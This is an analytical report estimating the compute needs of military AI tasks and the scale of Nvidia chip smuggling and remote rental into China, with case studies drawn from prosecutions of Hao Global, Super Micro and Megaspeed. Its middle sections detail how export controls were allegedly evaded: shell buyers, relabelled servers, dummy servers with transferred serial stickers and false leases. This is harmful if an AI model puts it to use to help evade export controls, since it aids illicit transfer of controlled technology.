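Most military machine learning uses models far smaller than those behind chatbots. Armed forces rarely publish their training compute, so civilian models for similar tasks are the best guide.

Training an image-recognition model takes little compute. ResNet-50, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015 and which engineers still use as a starting point, does about 3.8 billion multiplications and as many additions per picture. Training it for 90 passes over 1.28 million photographs takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could finish in about two hours at 40% utilisation. Training Meta's Segment Anything, a 2023 model that can outline almost any object in a picture, took 68 hours on 256 A100s. Eight H100s could do the same work in about a month.

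Running such a model over a lot of imagery also takes little compute. The Earth's land surface, photographed at half a metre per pixel, would fill about 12 billion images of the size ResNet-50 uses. One H100 could classify them all in under three days at 40% utilisation. Real systems look at overlapping images, use larger models and run the chip less efficiently, but even if they needed a hundred times as much GPU time, 100 H100s could finish the job in three days. Obtaining the images and labelled examples of military targets is likely to be harder than obtaining the GPUs.

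Drone guidance can need even less. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich published Swift, a system that beat human champions at drone racing. Its main training run took 50 minutes on a workstation with one consumer graphics card. But Swift flew a known course, while a military drone has to cope with unfamiliar ground, bad weather and jamming, so one card is a lower limit. The finished model must also run on a small, light chip aboard the drone, which limits the model's size no matter how large the training cluster is.

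For signals analysis, O'Shea, Roy and Clancy trained networks in 2018 to distinguish 24 ways of encoding information in a radio wave. Their public dataset has about 2.5 million short recordings, which contain roughly a fortieth as many numbers as the photographs used to train ResNet-50. The networks were also smaller than ResNet-50, so a single GPU is enough to train them. A military service that wants to classify every signal over a region would need far more chips to run its models than to train them, but nobody publishes how many.

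Planning is more demanding. In 2019, Google DeepMind built AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. It trained a league of 12 agents, each on 32 of Google's own AI chips for 44 days. The whole league used about as much computing power as 50 H100s. The agents could play millions of games because StarCraft has exact rules, whereas a war-planning model has to learn from a simulation that may be wrong.

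The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, now often wants a language model for this kind of work. Its units have asked for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths and help to command groups of unmanned vehicles, according to McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. These buyers avoid the cost of training a language model from scratch because DeepSeek has already paid it.

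### Biological models

Biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, its 98-billion-parameter protein model from 2024. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and Nvidia, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which implies training compute of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, training ESM3 would take about 350 H100s and training Evo 2 about 700.

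These are among the largest biological models, and they need about a tenth as many chips as GPT-4. President Biden's October 2023 executive order reflected this difference. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³ FLOP, which 32 H100s could reach in 90 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

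Training compute is a weak measure of biological weapons risk. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, so it is less capable with those viruses than a model of the same size could be. A biological weapons programme would also need laboratories, materials and skilled people.

### What the Chinese military tries to buy

Chinese purchasing records allow a rough check on these estimates. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022), the first detailed count, examined 66,000 records that military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, an average of four per contract. Nearly all the chips were American designs, and it found no orders for high-end Chinese alternatives. Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence at the time, so the study shows demand for American chips but not smuggling.

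Later studies cover the years of export controls. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the business-intelligence company WireScreen, draws on more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a particular chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

Individual orders are usually small.

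| Buyer or sample | Date | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| PLA research laboratory (McFaul and Bresnick) | May 2025 | 16 H100s requested |
| PLA cyber unit (The New York Times) | January 2024 | 4 servers of A100s requested |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school (AsiaOne) | October 2026 | 2 H200s bought |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school (AsiaOne) | January 2026 | 2 contracts for servers with 8 H200s each, 7 months |
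| National University of Defense Technology (WireScreen) | 2019–2025 | 474-node cluster, about $55 million |

Universities outside the armed forces show the same pattern. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counts at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) puts the average contract between Nvidia's Chinese partners and blacklisted or military-linked buyers at about $250,000, though not all of those contracts included Nvidia products. At C4ADS's price, that would buy eight chips, the usual number in one server.

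The defence university's cluster is the exception. Each of its nodes cost about 835,000 yuan, roughly as much as the two H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical bought. If each node held two to eight GPUs, the cluster had about 950 to 3,800 GPUs. That is enough for serious simulation or training a biological model, but far too few for training a frontier language model.

Renting can hide the use of larger numbers of GPUs. The PLA's logistics force agreed to buy 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) of GPU time from a commercial provider. At the $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assumed, this would pay for about 110 to 210 GPUs running for a year.

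If each of the 322 records that name one of WireScreen's four chips represented one eight-GPU server, the total would be about 2,600 chips. Most would be A100s and A800s, so together they would equal only about 1,200 H100e, or 0.2% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025. But the records are a poor basis for a total. They include failed and repeated tenders, show agreements to supply chips but not whether the chips were delivered, and omit secret purchases, which may well be the largest. McFaul and Bresnick say that their own documents can't establish how many American chips the PLA uses.

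### How much computing a military can use

Nvidia argues that these numbers are too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and called the idea that China's military relies on a small number of Nvidia chips "silly". He also said China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military needs. Jensen Huang has also said the PLA would not trust American chips for security reasons.

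The 100,000-chip comparison fits the largest training runs but is misleading for smaller military tasks. The PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to study infrared and electromagnetic signatures with existing DeepSeek and Qwen models, which doesn't require a frontier cluster. Analysts cited in Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* consider even laboratory-scale access enough to adapt open-weight models for military research, cyber operations or autonomous weapons. If most military tasks need few chips, we would expect small orders.

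Nvidia's point about domestic chips is stronger. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that The New York Times cites, expects Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026, and the PLA now awards contracts for systems that use Huawei's AI chips. But military buyers kept asking for Nvidia chips after the controls, sometimes through shell companies. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which builds military supercomputers, had to relist some tenders after they failed. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, estimates that the military took about a year to adapt. Buyers would probably not have gone to this trouble if domestic chips served them equally well. Some may have wanted Nvidia chips because their software was written for them, a problem that time and money can solve. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that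 in November 2026 a US congressional commission still judged Chinese processors to be behind American ones.

Militaries need many chips when they use large models continuously. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model of DeepSeek-V3's size to process a billion documents a day, each about 1,000 tokens long. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and does about two operations per parameter when processing text, so the job takes 7.4 × 10²² FLOP a day. That would occupy about 2,100 H100s at 40% utilisation. Processing audio and video as well would require more.

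Fleets of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without constant supervision, could need more GPUs. DeepSeek disclosed that over 24 hours in February 2025 it used an average of about 1,800 H800s to read 608 billion tokens and write 168 billion. That output is equivalent to about 97,000 agents each writing 20 tokens a second nonstop, or 54 agents per GPU. At that rate, 10,000 agents would need about 190 GPUs and a million would need about 19,000. Agents that read long files or use a larger model could need several times as many.

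The number of GPUs needed for cyber operations varies widely. The PLA unit that asked for four A100 servers wanted them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Each extra random character in a password multiplies the number of possible guesses by up to 95, so an attacker with a hundred times as many GPUs can crack passwords little more than one character longer in the same time. Extra GPUs are more useful for running AI agents that search for weaknesses in software, because each agent can work on a different target. These agents also benefit from a better model, since defenders use AI too. Translating documents involves no such competition, and last year's open-weight model may be good enough for years.

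McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA benefits from more computing power than its own chips provide, because it uses models that civilian companies trained, often on American chips. They therefore expect that slowing those companies would also slow the military. Their argument is most convincing for cyber operations and other tasks where an advantage depends on having a model as good as the opponent's. It is weaker for image recognition or drone guidance, which a few servers can support. Even the hundreds of chips a year that CNAS considered tolerable would fill dozens of eight-GPU servers, so restrictions on smuggling are unlikely to deprive the PLA of the chips it needs for these smaller tasks.

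### Orders of magnitude

In this table, "published" means a developer or purchasing record gives the quantity, and "derived" means the quantity follows from published figures and the assumptions above. GPU counts are for H100s unless the table names another chip.

| Task | GPUs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matching ASCI Red's speed of 1996 | 1 | Derived |
| Matching El Capitan's Linpack speed | About 46,000 | Derived |
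| One group's structural and fluid simulations | At least 24 A100s | Published |
| A complete hypersonic design programme | – | Unknown |
| Training an image classifier | 1, for hours | Derived |
| Training a general image-outlining model | 8, for a month | Derived |
| Training a drone to race on a known course | 1 consumer card, for 50 minutes | Published |
| Training a radio-signal classifier | 1 | Derived |
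| Sorting all radio signals over a region | – | Unknown |
| Training agents for a complex strategy game | About 50, for 44 days | Derived |
| Military research with an existing language model | 16 | Published request |
| Training a large protein or DNA model | 350–700, for 90 days | Derived |
| Reading a billion documents a day | About 2,100 | Derived |
| Running 10,000 agents nonstop | About 190 | Derived |
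| Running a million agents nonstop | About 19,000 | Derived |
| All AI computing used by the PLA | – | Unknown |

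## How restricted chips are diverted or rented

Nearly all smuggled GPUs are first sold lawfully. Nvidia sells its chips to companies that build them into servers, usually eight to a server, and these companies sell the servers to distributors, cloud providers and other businesses. For most of the period that the known cases cover, exporters needed a licence to send a restricted server to China or Hong Kong but not to Singapore or Malaysia. A smuggler therefore mainly needed a buyer outside China whose order looked genuine.

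In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas divides the smuggling route into four stages: buying the chips, getting them past customs, moving them out of port, and sending them through another country (transshipment). He identifies 11 tactics and argues that smuggling is probably more common than officials suspect, because smugglers can combine several tactics in one shipment. The schemes in the US prosecutions usually combine a false buyer with a stop in South-East Asia.

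### Carriers, shell companies and brokers

Smugglers can carry a few chips in a suitcase. Epoch AI, citing journalists' reports, lists a college student who moved six A100s and a merchant in Shenzhen who dealt in 60. Six A100s equal 1.9 H100 equivalents (H100e), so it would take more than 500 trips with six A100s each to supply 1,000 H100e.

A shell company can order whole servers. Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, allege that Janford Realtor had never completed a property deal but acted as the buyer for GPUs bound for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Epoch AI puts the quantity at 400 A100s, equivalent to 126 H100s. That would contribute little to training a language model, but it is about 16 times what the Xi'an engineering institute rented for its simulations.

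The case against Hao Global is better established because the Texas company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, according to the prosecutors' announcement in EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive for ten years. In October 2024 he began using it to order H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, working from an empty office suite with a false address.

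Hsu's first deal was worth $10.8 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, which draws on court documents. He inspected the chips on 12 November 2024 and described them as "Computer Servers" in the shipping papers. The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong.

By May 2025 Hsu had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips. He paid $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Epoch AI puts this at 1,776 GPUs, based on the plea deal, which implies a plausible price of about $28,000 each. US authorities stopped roughly another $100 million worth from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu funded the orders with more than $50 million in wire transfers from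 China, some of it from a Hong Kong logistics company. Prosecutors did not say who ended up using the chips or whether any government was involved.

In December 2025, prosecutors announced allegations against two other men, whom they connect with the same logistics company. They accuse Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, of obtaining GPUs through buyers who claimed that the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers at a New Jersey warehouse then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a company that does not exist. An undercover agent watched them do it on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing company, allegedly helped to recruit inspectors for the mislabelled goods and told them not to reveal where the chips were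 going.

False buyers can also be abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that three other defendants, Zheng, Kelly and English, began ordering servers from a California company in May 2023 in the names of Thai businesses, intending to send the servers to China. In a Los Angeles case, the papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left the United States, so a customs officer who checked only the papers would have had no reason to stop the goods.

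Some brokers handle larger quantities. Epoch AI's table attributes about 5,600 H100s to a case involving a man called Li Ming and about 10,000 to one involving the company Aperia, though it lists both as allegations. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 GPUs for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. For an order of that size, the buyer needs a data centre or a convincing imitation of one, not just a false address.

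### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a California company, builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert Super Micro servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The scheme began around October 2023, when BIS closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell H800s to China.

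The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its Taiwan site, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, which nobody involved had a licence to do.

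Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is the only amount they specify, although press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had no room for the servers it was buying and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the servers arrived. It estimates that $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 GPUs, half of them B200s, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. If the $510 million bought the same mix, about 16,000 GPUs, equivalent to 29,000 H100s, went to China in roughly three weeks. GPT-4's final training run would take fewer than 7,000 H100s for 90 days.

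Insiders at Super Micro made this volume possible. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space.

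The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers that looked real but did not work. In August 2025, compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1, which would have held about 17,000 GPUs if they were real. Prosecutors say they were dummies. Some of the same dummies were allegedly shown to Commerce Department inspectors in December. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies. Prosecutors allege that Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

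Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express) and *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) both give that date, but EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him in September 2027.

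Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026. He is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a scheme, but prosecutors still have to prove Liaw's part in it.

Super Micro is not a defendant. It told AP that the alleged conduct violated its policies, and in August it said a review by independent directors had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. The ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

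Prosecutors did not name the Chinese buyers in their announcement. Tom's Hardware reports in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that the pass-through company was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, which denies receiving them. If Alibaba did receive them, one company may hold enough of them for a large training run.

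In a smaller case, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in California, in early October 2026 and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. If the accusation is true, the servers would contain nearly 10,000 GPUs, based on Epoch AI's average price for the Super Micro servers.

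Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August over 130 servers with B300 chips, and allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At eight GPUs each, those 74 would hold 592 B300s, or about 1,500 H100-equivalents for AI work. Weapons simulation is an unlikely purpose because the B300 has weak double-precision performance.

### Using chips without importing them

A Chinese company can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet (remote access). This works well for training because the heaviest traffic is between the chips, inside the data centre. The 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1-405B would take up about 62 terabytes at four bytes per token, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could deliver in 14 hours. The finished model, at two bytes per parameter, could be sent back in about 11 minutes.

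Export controls traditionally apply to the movement of goods, and an engineer in Hangzhou can use a chip in Malaysia remotely without moving it. Since 2023, US rules have restricted shipments of advanced chips to data centres abroad on behalf of Chinese companies, but a foreign company could buy the chips for itself and rent them to Chinese customers. In April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. The November 2026 licence requirement now covers many of these rentals.

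While it was lawful, renting had several advantages over smuggling. The customer got the newest chips, already linked together in a working data centre, without paying a smuggler's premium. A lawful operator can also get service and support from Nvidia, which told AP that it provides neither for diverted systems. But the customer doesn't control the building, and the operator can cut off access. A weapons laboratory would also have to send its data to a foreign company, so renting abroad suits an internet company much better than a military.

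In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese internet company Tencent, for example, was using Nvidia chips through Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing software into data centres. Datasection agreed in July 2025 to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s for a site near Osaka, and the equipment reached Japan in August, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. It later ordered 10,000 B300s for $521 million for a second site in Sydney.

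Those 15,000 chips equal about 37,500 H100e, or about 21 times what Hsu got into China. Sources told the Financial Times that Datasection had reserved most of them for Tencent for three years. Datasection said the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. It would not confirm that Tencent was the customer, and it kept the right to end the contracts if US rules changed.

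Malaysia has similar arrangements. *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, describes a network of dozens of Nvidia partners that set up data centres in places like Malaysia. Customers such as Alibaba could use these data centres remotely. The chips don't count towards smuggling estimates because they never enter China, but they reduce the number that a Chinese company needs to smuggle.

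### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, rents out computing power, and US authorities suspect it may also have diverted chips. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs.

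Epoch AI treats the 50,000 missing chips as possibly diverted. It assumes that 80% were B200s, which would make the gap about 111,000 H100e, but the low end of its range is zero. Some of the chips could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, and a count of chips missing from Malaysia can't show how many reached China. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that The New York Times has separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed. With eight GPUs each, those servers would account for about 6% of the missing chips if they came from that stock.

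On 1 December 2026 Reuters published details from 110 internal contract approvals, worth $13.3 billion in total, that Megaspeed recorded in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. The prices suggest that the ordinary servers had eight GPUs each and that each "computing module" with GB300s was a rack of 72 GPUs.

| Recorded hardware orders | Value | GPUs (derived) | H100e (derived) |
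|---|---|---|---|
| 3,450 servers with H100s | $843 million | 27,600 | 27,600 |
| 3,066 servers with H200s | About $746 million | 24,500 | 24,500 |
| 166 H800 units | $42 million | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 249 GB300 racks and components | $940 million | 17,900 | 44,800 |
| Total | About $2.6 billion | 71,000 | 98,000 |

These orders make up only a fifth of the $13.3 billion. Much of the rest is deposits, rental agreements, building leases and loans, and some entries seem to concern the same machines. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, signed a $1.1 billion supplement for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. A B300 performs about 2.5 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so a rack of 72 provides 180 petaflops and 249 racks provide exactly 44,820. Apex was almost certainly renting the GB300 racks that Megaspeed had ordered from its supplier. Another Apex agreement covers 2,248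 modules, the same number as in Megaspeed's largest order of H200 servers.

If that reading is right, Megaspeed bought at least some of its hardware to rent to Alibaba. Megaspeed also recorded an $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia and a proposed deal for another 100 megawatts. It seems to have been arranging real buildings, unlike Company-1, which allegedly needed false leases because it had nowhere to put its servers. Real hosting does not rule out diversion, though, because a company with many genuine servers could hide that some were missing.

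The largest entries involving Apex are refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, both from March 2025. At about $3.5 million per unit, these were probably racks too. If so, they would hold about 76,000 GPUs, or 190,000 H100e. But Reuters could not establish which transactions were completed, or whether the companies obtained any required licences. The documents don't identify the final users of the computing power or show whether Chinese companies used it remotely, and they don't show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

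US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Yet Megaspeed's records show that it ordered 249 GB300 racks in July. The seller was Aivres, a California server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US blacklisted in 2023. If Aivres delivered the racks, Nvidia's refusal to sell had little effect, because Megaspeed could buy the same chips from a server maker instead. Nvidia now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

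On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence to receive goods under US export controls. The department cited a significant risk of diversion and will refuse licence applications by default. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period.

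Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the US National Security Council, considers the listing largely ineffective. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) explains that the department did not apply the rule that extends US controls to certain goods made abroad, so foreign-made chips could still reach Megaspeed unless another control covers them.

The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Reuters could not verify reports that she has links to the Chinese government, and China calls them groundless. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity, and took some of their assets as collateral. A person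 familiar with the deal told The Business Times that such prepayments are common in the industry (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*).

### What each route can carry in a year

Annual rates make the routes easier to compare, though most of the rates are based on a single case. The Super Micro rate is Epoch AI's range divided evenly over two years. The Megaspeed rate counts only the missing B200s, which the company is unlikely to have received before 2025.

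| Route | H100e a year | Basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier with six A100s a week | About 100 | Derived from one reported trip | Luggage and customs checks |
| One shell company | About 3,000 | Hao Global's rate, admitted | Cash, and a supplier that asks few questions |
| One large broker | 2,000–10,000 per case | Alleged or reported | Installation checks on big orders |
| Insiders at a server maker | 35,000–70,000 | Super Micro, partly admitted | Audits and storage space |
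| A cloud company that diverts its own chips | 0–100,000 | Megaspeed's gap, unproven | Counts of installed chips |
| Renting from one foreign operator | About 37,500 available at once | Datasection, reported | Licences and data-centre construction |

Smugglers can expand the smaller routes by adding shell companies. Eighteen companies working at Hao Global's rate could bring in 54,000 H100e a year, the upper estimate of what is needed to train a model at last year's frontier. Each company would need its own suppliers and false papers, and a laboratory would have to buy from all 18. The Super Micro scheme allegedly moved more than half of the 54,000 in three weeks, but it depended on a few people whose arrest could end it.

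Chip supply also limits large schemes. Nvidia can't make enough of its newest GPUs to meet demand, so a pass-through company needs somebody to approve a large allocation to a little-known customer. Liaw and Chang allegedly provided that help at Super Micro. A smuggler without such contacts can pay more or accept older chips, but is unlikely to get thousands of B200s in a month.

The new licence rule could make renting harder just as prosecutors break up some of the large smuggling networks. A company that loses its rented chips keeps the models it trained on them but has to find other hardware to train the next one. Some of these companies may turn to smugglers, and would be bigger customers than the universities and military units that order a server or two at a time.

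## How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, so every national total is an estimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) explains why there is no count. An American chip company faces criminal penalties only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so it has little reason to find out where its chips end up. BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly keep it from investigating inside China. Researchers could trace American chips in Russian weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had recovered, but no one collects evidence that way in China. Any estimate of the total therefore has to start from the cases that became public and guess how much smuggling they leave out.

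Most published estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates a total. The estimate is the median result, and the range covers 90% or 95% of the results.

### What researchers expected in 2023

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected hundreds of controlled chips to reach China that year, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000. For 2025, they estimated that smugglers aiming for large quantities could move 5,500 chips if the United States took no new countermeasures. The range for that estimate was 150 to 200,000, with about a 20% chance of more than 25,000.

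Grunewald and Aird modelled two ways of smuggling chips. In the first, smugglers set up many shell companies in several countries, and each places small orders with distributors. The estimate for this method was 1,500 GPUs a year (range 10 to 190,000). In the second, smugglers set up a few real cloud companies, buy in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers, and send a large part of the chips on to China. The estimate for this method was 14,000 a year (range 900 to 210,000). It would also be cheaper, with smuggling costs reducing the computing power a buyer gets per dollar by about 3%, compared with 20% for the shell companies. Grunewald and Aird put their overall estimate between the two, partly because they had a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks from afar.

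The CNAS paper of the same month used the same two routes. It concluded that a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, although its simulated results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Grunewald and Fist later restated their 2023 forecast as a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024.

Grunewald and Aird's median forecasts were much too low. The Super Micro scheme alone allegedly sent about 16,000 GPUs to China in three weeks of 2025, nearly three times what they expected for the whole year. The error looks smaller as a share of world supply. They thought 200,000 chips, their best case for smugglers, would be about 4% of the controlled chips produced in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025 is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so smugglers roughly matched that best case.

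### The estimate for 2024

By June 2025, journalists had reported enough cases for Grunewald and Fist to replace some of their guesses. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. For the smaller-scale route, they multiplied the number of vendors selling banned chips by the number each sold in a year. For the larger-scale route, they estimated the number of front companies and how much they ordered. They then weighted the two routes by how likely each was and combined them.

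They also searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers said how much stock they had, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 GPUs

which is the source of their figure of about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. It is weak evidence for a total. Stock figures came from only one of the three platforms, and not for every listing there. Some listings were probably fake, and two sellers may have been advertising the same servers. On the other hand, large buyers negotiate directly with suppliers and would not show up in the search. Grunewald and Fist say that the listings mainly show that a market exists.

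They write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, and in another that more than 100,000 is "more likely than not". The weaker wording fits their model better, because the model's distribution starts at 10,000 and so includes many totals below 100,000.

On their figures, smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. The share is modest because China also bought a reported one million H20s that year, and Huawei obtained chips from manufacturers in Taiwan and China.

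Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and extended the series to 2025, for which he estimated about 216,000 chips, or 312,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI, he estimated that 452,000 H100e had reached China in total, with a 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI dates this estimate to April 2025, which is probably a slip for April 2026, because CNAS did not publish the 2024 figure until June 2025.

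### Epoch AI's first method: counting diverted chips

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, once from the chips that left the legal supply chain and once from the chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding those where the chips are known to have been stopped. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100e, the Megaspeed case for 111,000, and the other ten cases for about 30,000 combined.

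Epoch AI then makes three adjustments. It discounts the total because some chips in the listed cases may never have arrived in China. It counts about 80% of what remains (90% range 61% to 94%) because some reports may be wrong or exaggerated. It then divides by the estimated share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found (median about 25%), because most smuggling probably goes undetected.

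A simplified version needs only a calculator. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the two largest cases (half to all of the Super Micro servers, none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips) gives 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 55,500 for Megaspeed. With the 30,000 from the other cases, about 191,000 H100e arrived. Then:

191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000 H100e

Without the first adjustment, the same calculation gives about 900,000.

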